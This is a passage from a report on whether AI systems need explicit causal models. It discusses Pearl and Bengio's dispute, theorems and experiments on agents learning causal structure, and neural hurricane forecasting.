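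Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, one can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff from enough of these switching points. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is only approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Their main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

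This theorem supports Pearl's side of the dispute in that no system can adapt to every such change without causal knowledge, whatever its architecture and training. But it also supports Bengio's side, because nobody has to supply that knowledge as a diagram if any training that produces a sufficiently adaptable agent also produces a causal model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such training exists. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal structure open, the agent can't learn the structure and so can't adapt. Their agent would find the hospital table from earlier in the report as ambiguous as anyone else would.

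The proof shows that the agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one, and an enormous table of correct decisions would meet that standard. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, a demanding requirement for a real system. The theorem excludes tasks such as chess, in which decisions affect the payoff by changing the environment, although the authors expect that they can extend it. It reaches only the second level of the ladder, so an agent could satisfy it and still be unable to answer counterfactual questions.

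An agent can learn how to acquire causal knowledge by imitating an expert. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert program. Each episode used a system of five variables, A to E, with different causal links. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In all of the recordings, D had no influence on E. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent found this link by experiment, and its actions were nearly optimal and closer to the expert's than those chosen by rules based on correlations.

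Lampinen and colleagues present this as a qualification of Pearl's earlier view that a system trained only to optimise some property of observed data stays on level one. They argue that passive data need not be observational, because the results in a scientific paper are still experimental results when somebody reads them instead of producing them. This goes further than Pearl's own account of text, since a language model can learn from text a method for reaching new conclusions as well as the conclusions of other people. The researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four written examples of experiments to find out which feature of an object earned a reward. It could then identify the relevant feature even when that feature had never been relevant in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations.

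This result does not contradict Pearl's ladder of causation, because the agent had to intervene in each new system rather than only observe it. The agent learned a procedure from the recordings but got the facts about each system from its own experiments. The systems were also small, with at most ten variables, which the researchers had already chosen and labelled in the main experiments.

Pearl now seems comfortable with machines that learn from experiments. When the host of The Peterman Pod asked whether a fleet of robots could supply the missing piece by running experiments and feeding the results back to a language model, he answered "Sure", and added that he wanted to know how humans do it. Bengio had made a similar point to him in 2020, describing interventions as a richer kind of data.

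### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a good test of the expediency argument because meteorologists already have what Pearl recommends, explicit models of how the data come about. These models use equations that describe how air, heat and moisture move. A neural network trained on past weather now predicts where hurricanes will go more accurately than these models do.

Google DeepMind's weather model can give an extra day of warning of a cyclone, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had been more accurate that year than those of any other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. When Hurricane Isaias followed in early October, conventional models at first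 forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

Most of the network's training data had already been interpreted using physical theory, so its success is less clearly a victory for data fitting than it looks. The network learned from these interpretations much as language models learn from the conclusions of doctors. The first stage of training used only ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces ERA5 by combining measurements with a physical forecasting model, which fills in the temperature, wind and humidity where there were no instruments. Later stages added the starting conditions of the centre's operational forecasts, which are produced in a similar way,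 and records of past storms that meteorologists had compiled.

The parallel is imperfect because a medical article may state that smoking causes cancer, whereas ERA5 contains no equations, and the network had to learn from the data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It predicted storm tracks more accurately than the equations do. The example supports Pearl's view of how to prepare a learner's data, since the forecasters' knowledge made the network's task much easier. It gives less support to the idea that the learner should keep using an explicit model afterwards.

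Forecasting is also a level-one task, since nobody intervenes between today's weather and the storm's arrival. Suppose an engineer proposed to weaken hurricanes by cooling the surface of the sea. A physical model could calculate the effect from its equations, though perhaps not accurately. The network was trained only on data from seas that cooled naturally, along with the winds and clouds that cooled them, so the engineer can't judge from its forecasting record whether to trust its answer.

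### Pearl's test

In the same podcast, Pearl proposed testing whether a language model can do the work of a scientist when it has raw data about patients, smoking and cancer and can run some experiments, but has no access to the articles on the internet. He thinks today's language models would fail. He expects general intelligence to come from combining their ability to estimate probabilities from limited samples with a calculus for interventions and counterfactuals. That gives data fitting a permanent role, which softens his 2020 forecast that the field's reliance on it would be temporary.

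This test needs a language model that has never read the articles on smoking and cancer, or a subject on which nobody has written. Disconnecting a model from the internet would not be enough, because the articles were in its training data. Vafa and colleagues tried something slightly similar with three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the gravitational force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and had them predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three models, so they failed because they did not recognise from the numbers that it applied. However, the models could not run experiments, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

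Lampinen's agent comes closer to the spirit of the test, since it ran its own experiments and was not trained on text. However, it had an expert to imitate, and its variables were already defined. The same would be true of the variables in Pearl's patient records, which already have separate columns for smoking and cancer. Pearl's example therefore skips the step of defining the variables, where the methods in the light tunnel described in the previous section failed.

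The ban on articles is also stricter than it sounds. Pearl told Mackenzie that people learn a great deal about causes from books, and that what sets them apart is an innate template for that knowledge. He often points out that a baby becomes quite intelligent without the internet. But his baby discovers which toys make a noise, whereas establishing that smoking causes cancer took many scientists who had read one another's work.
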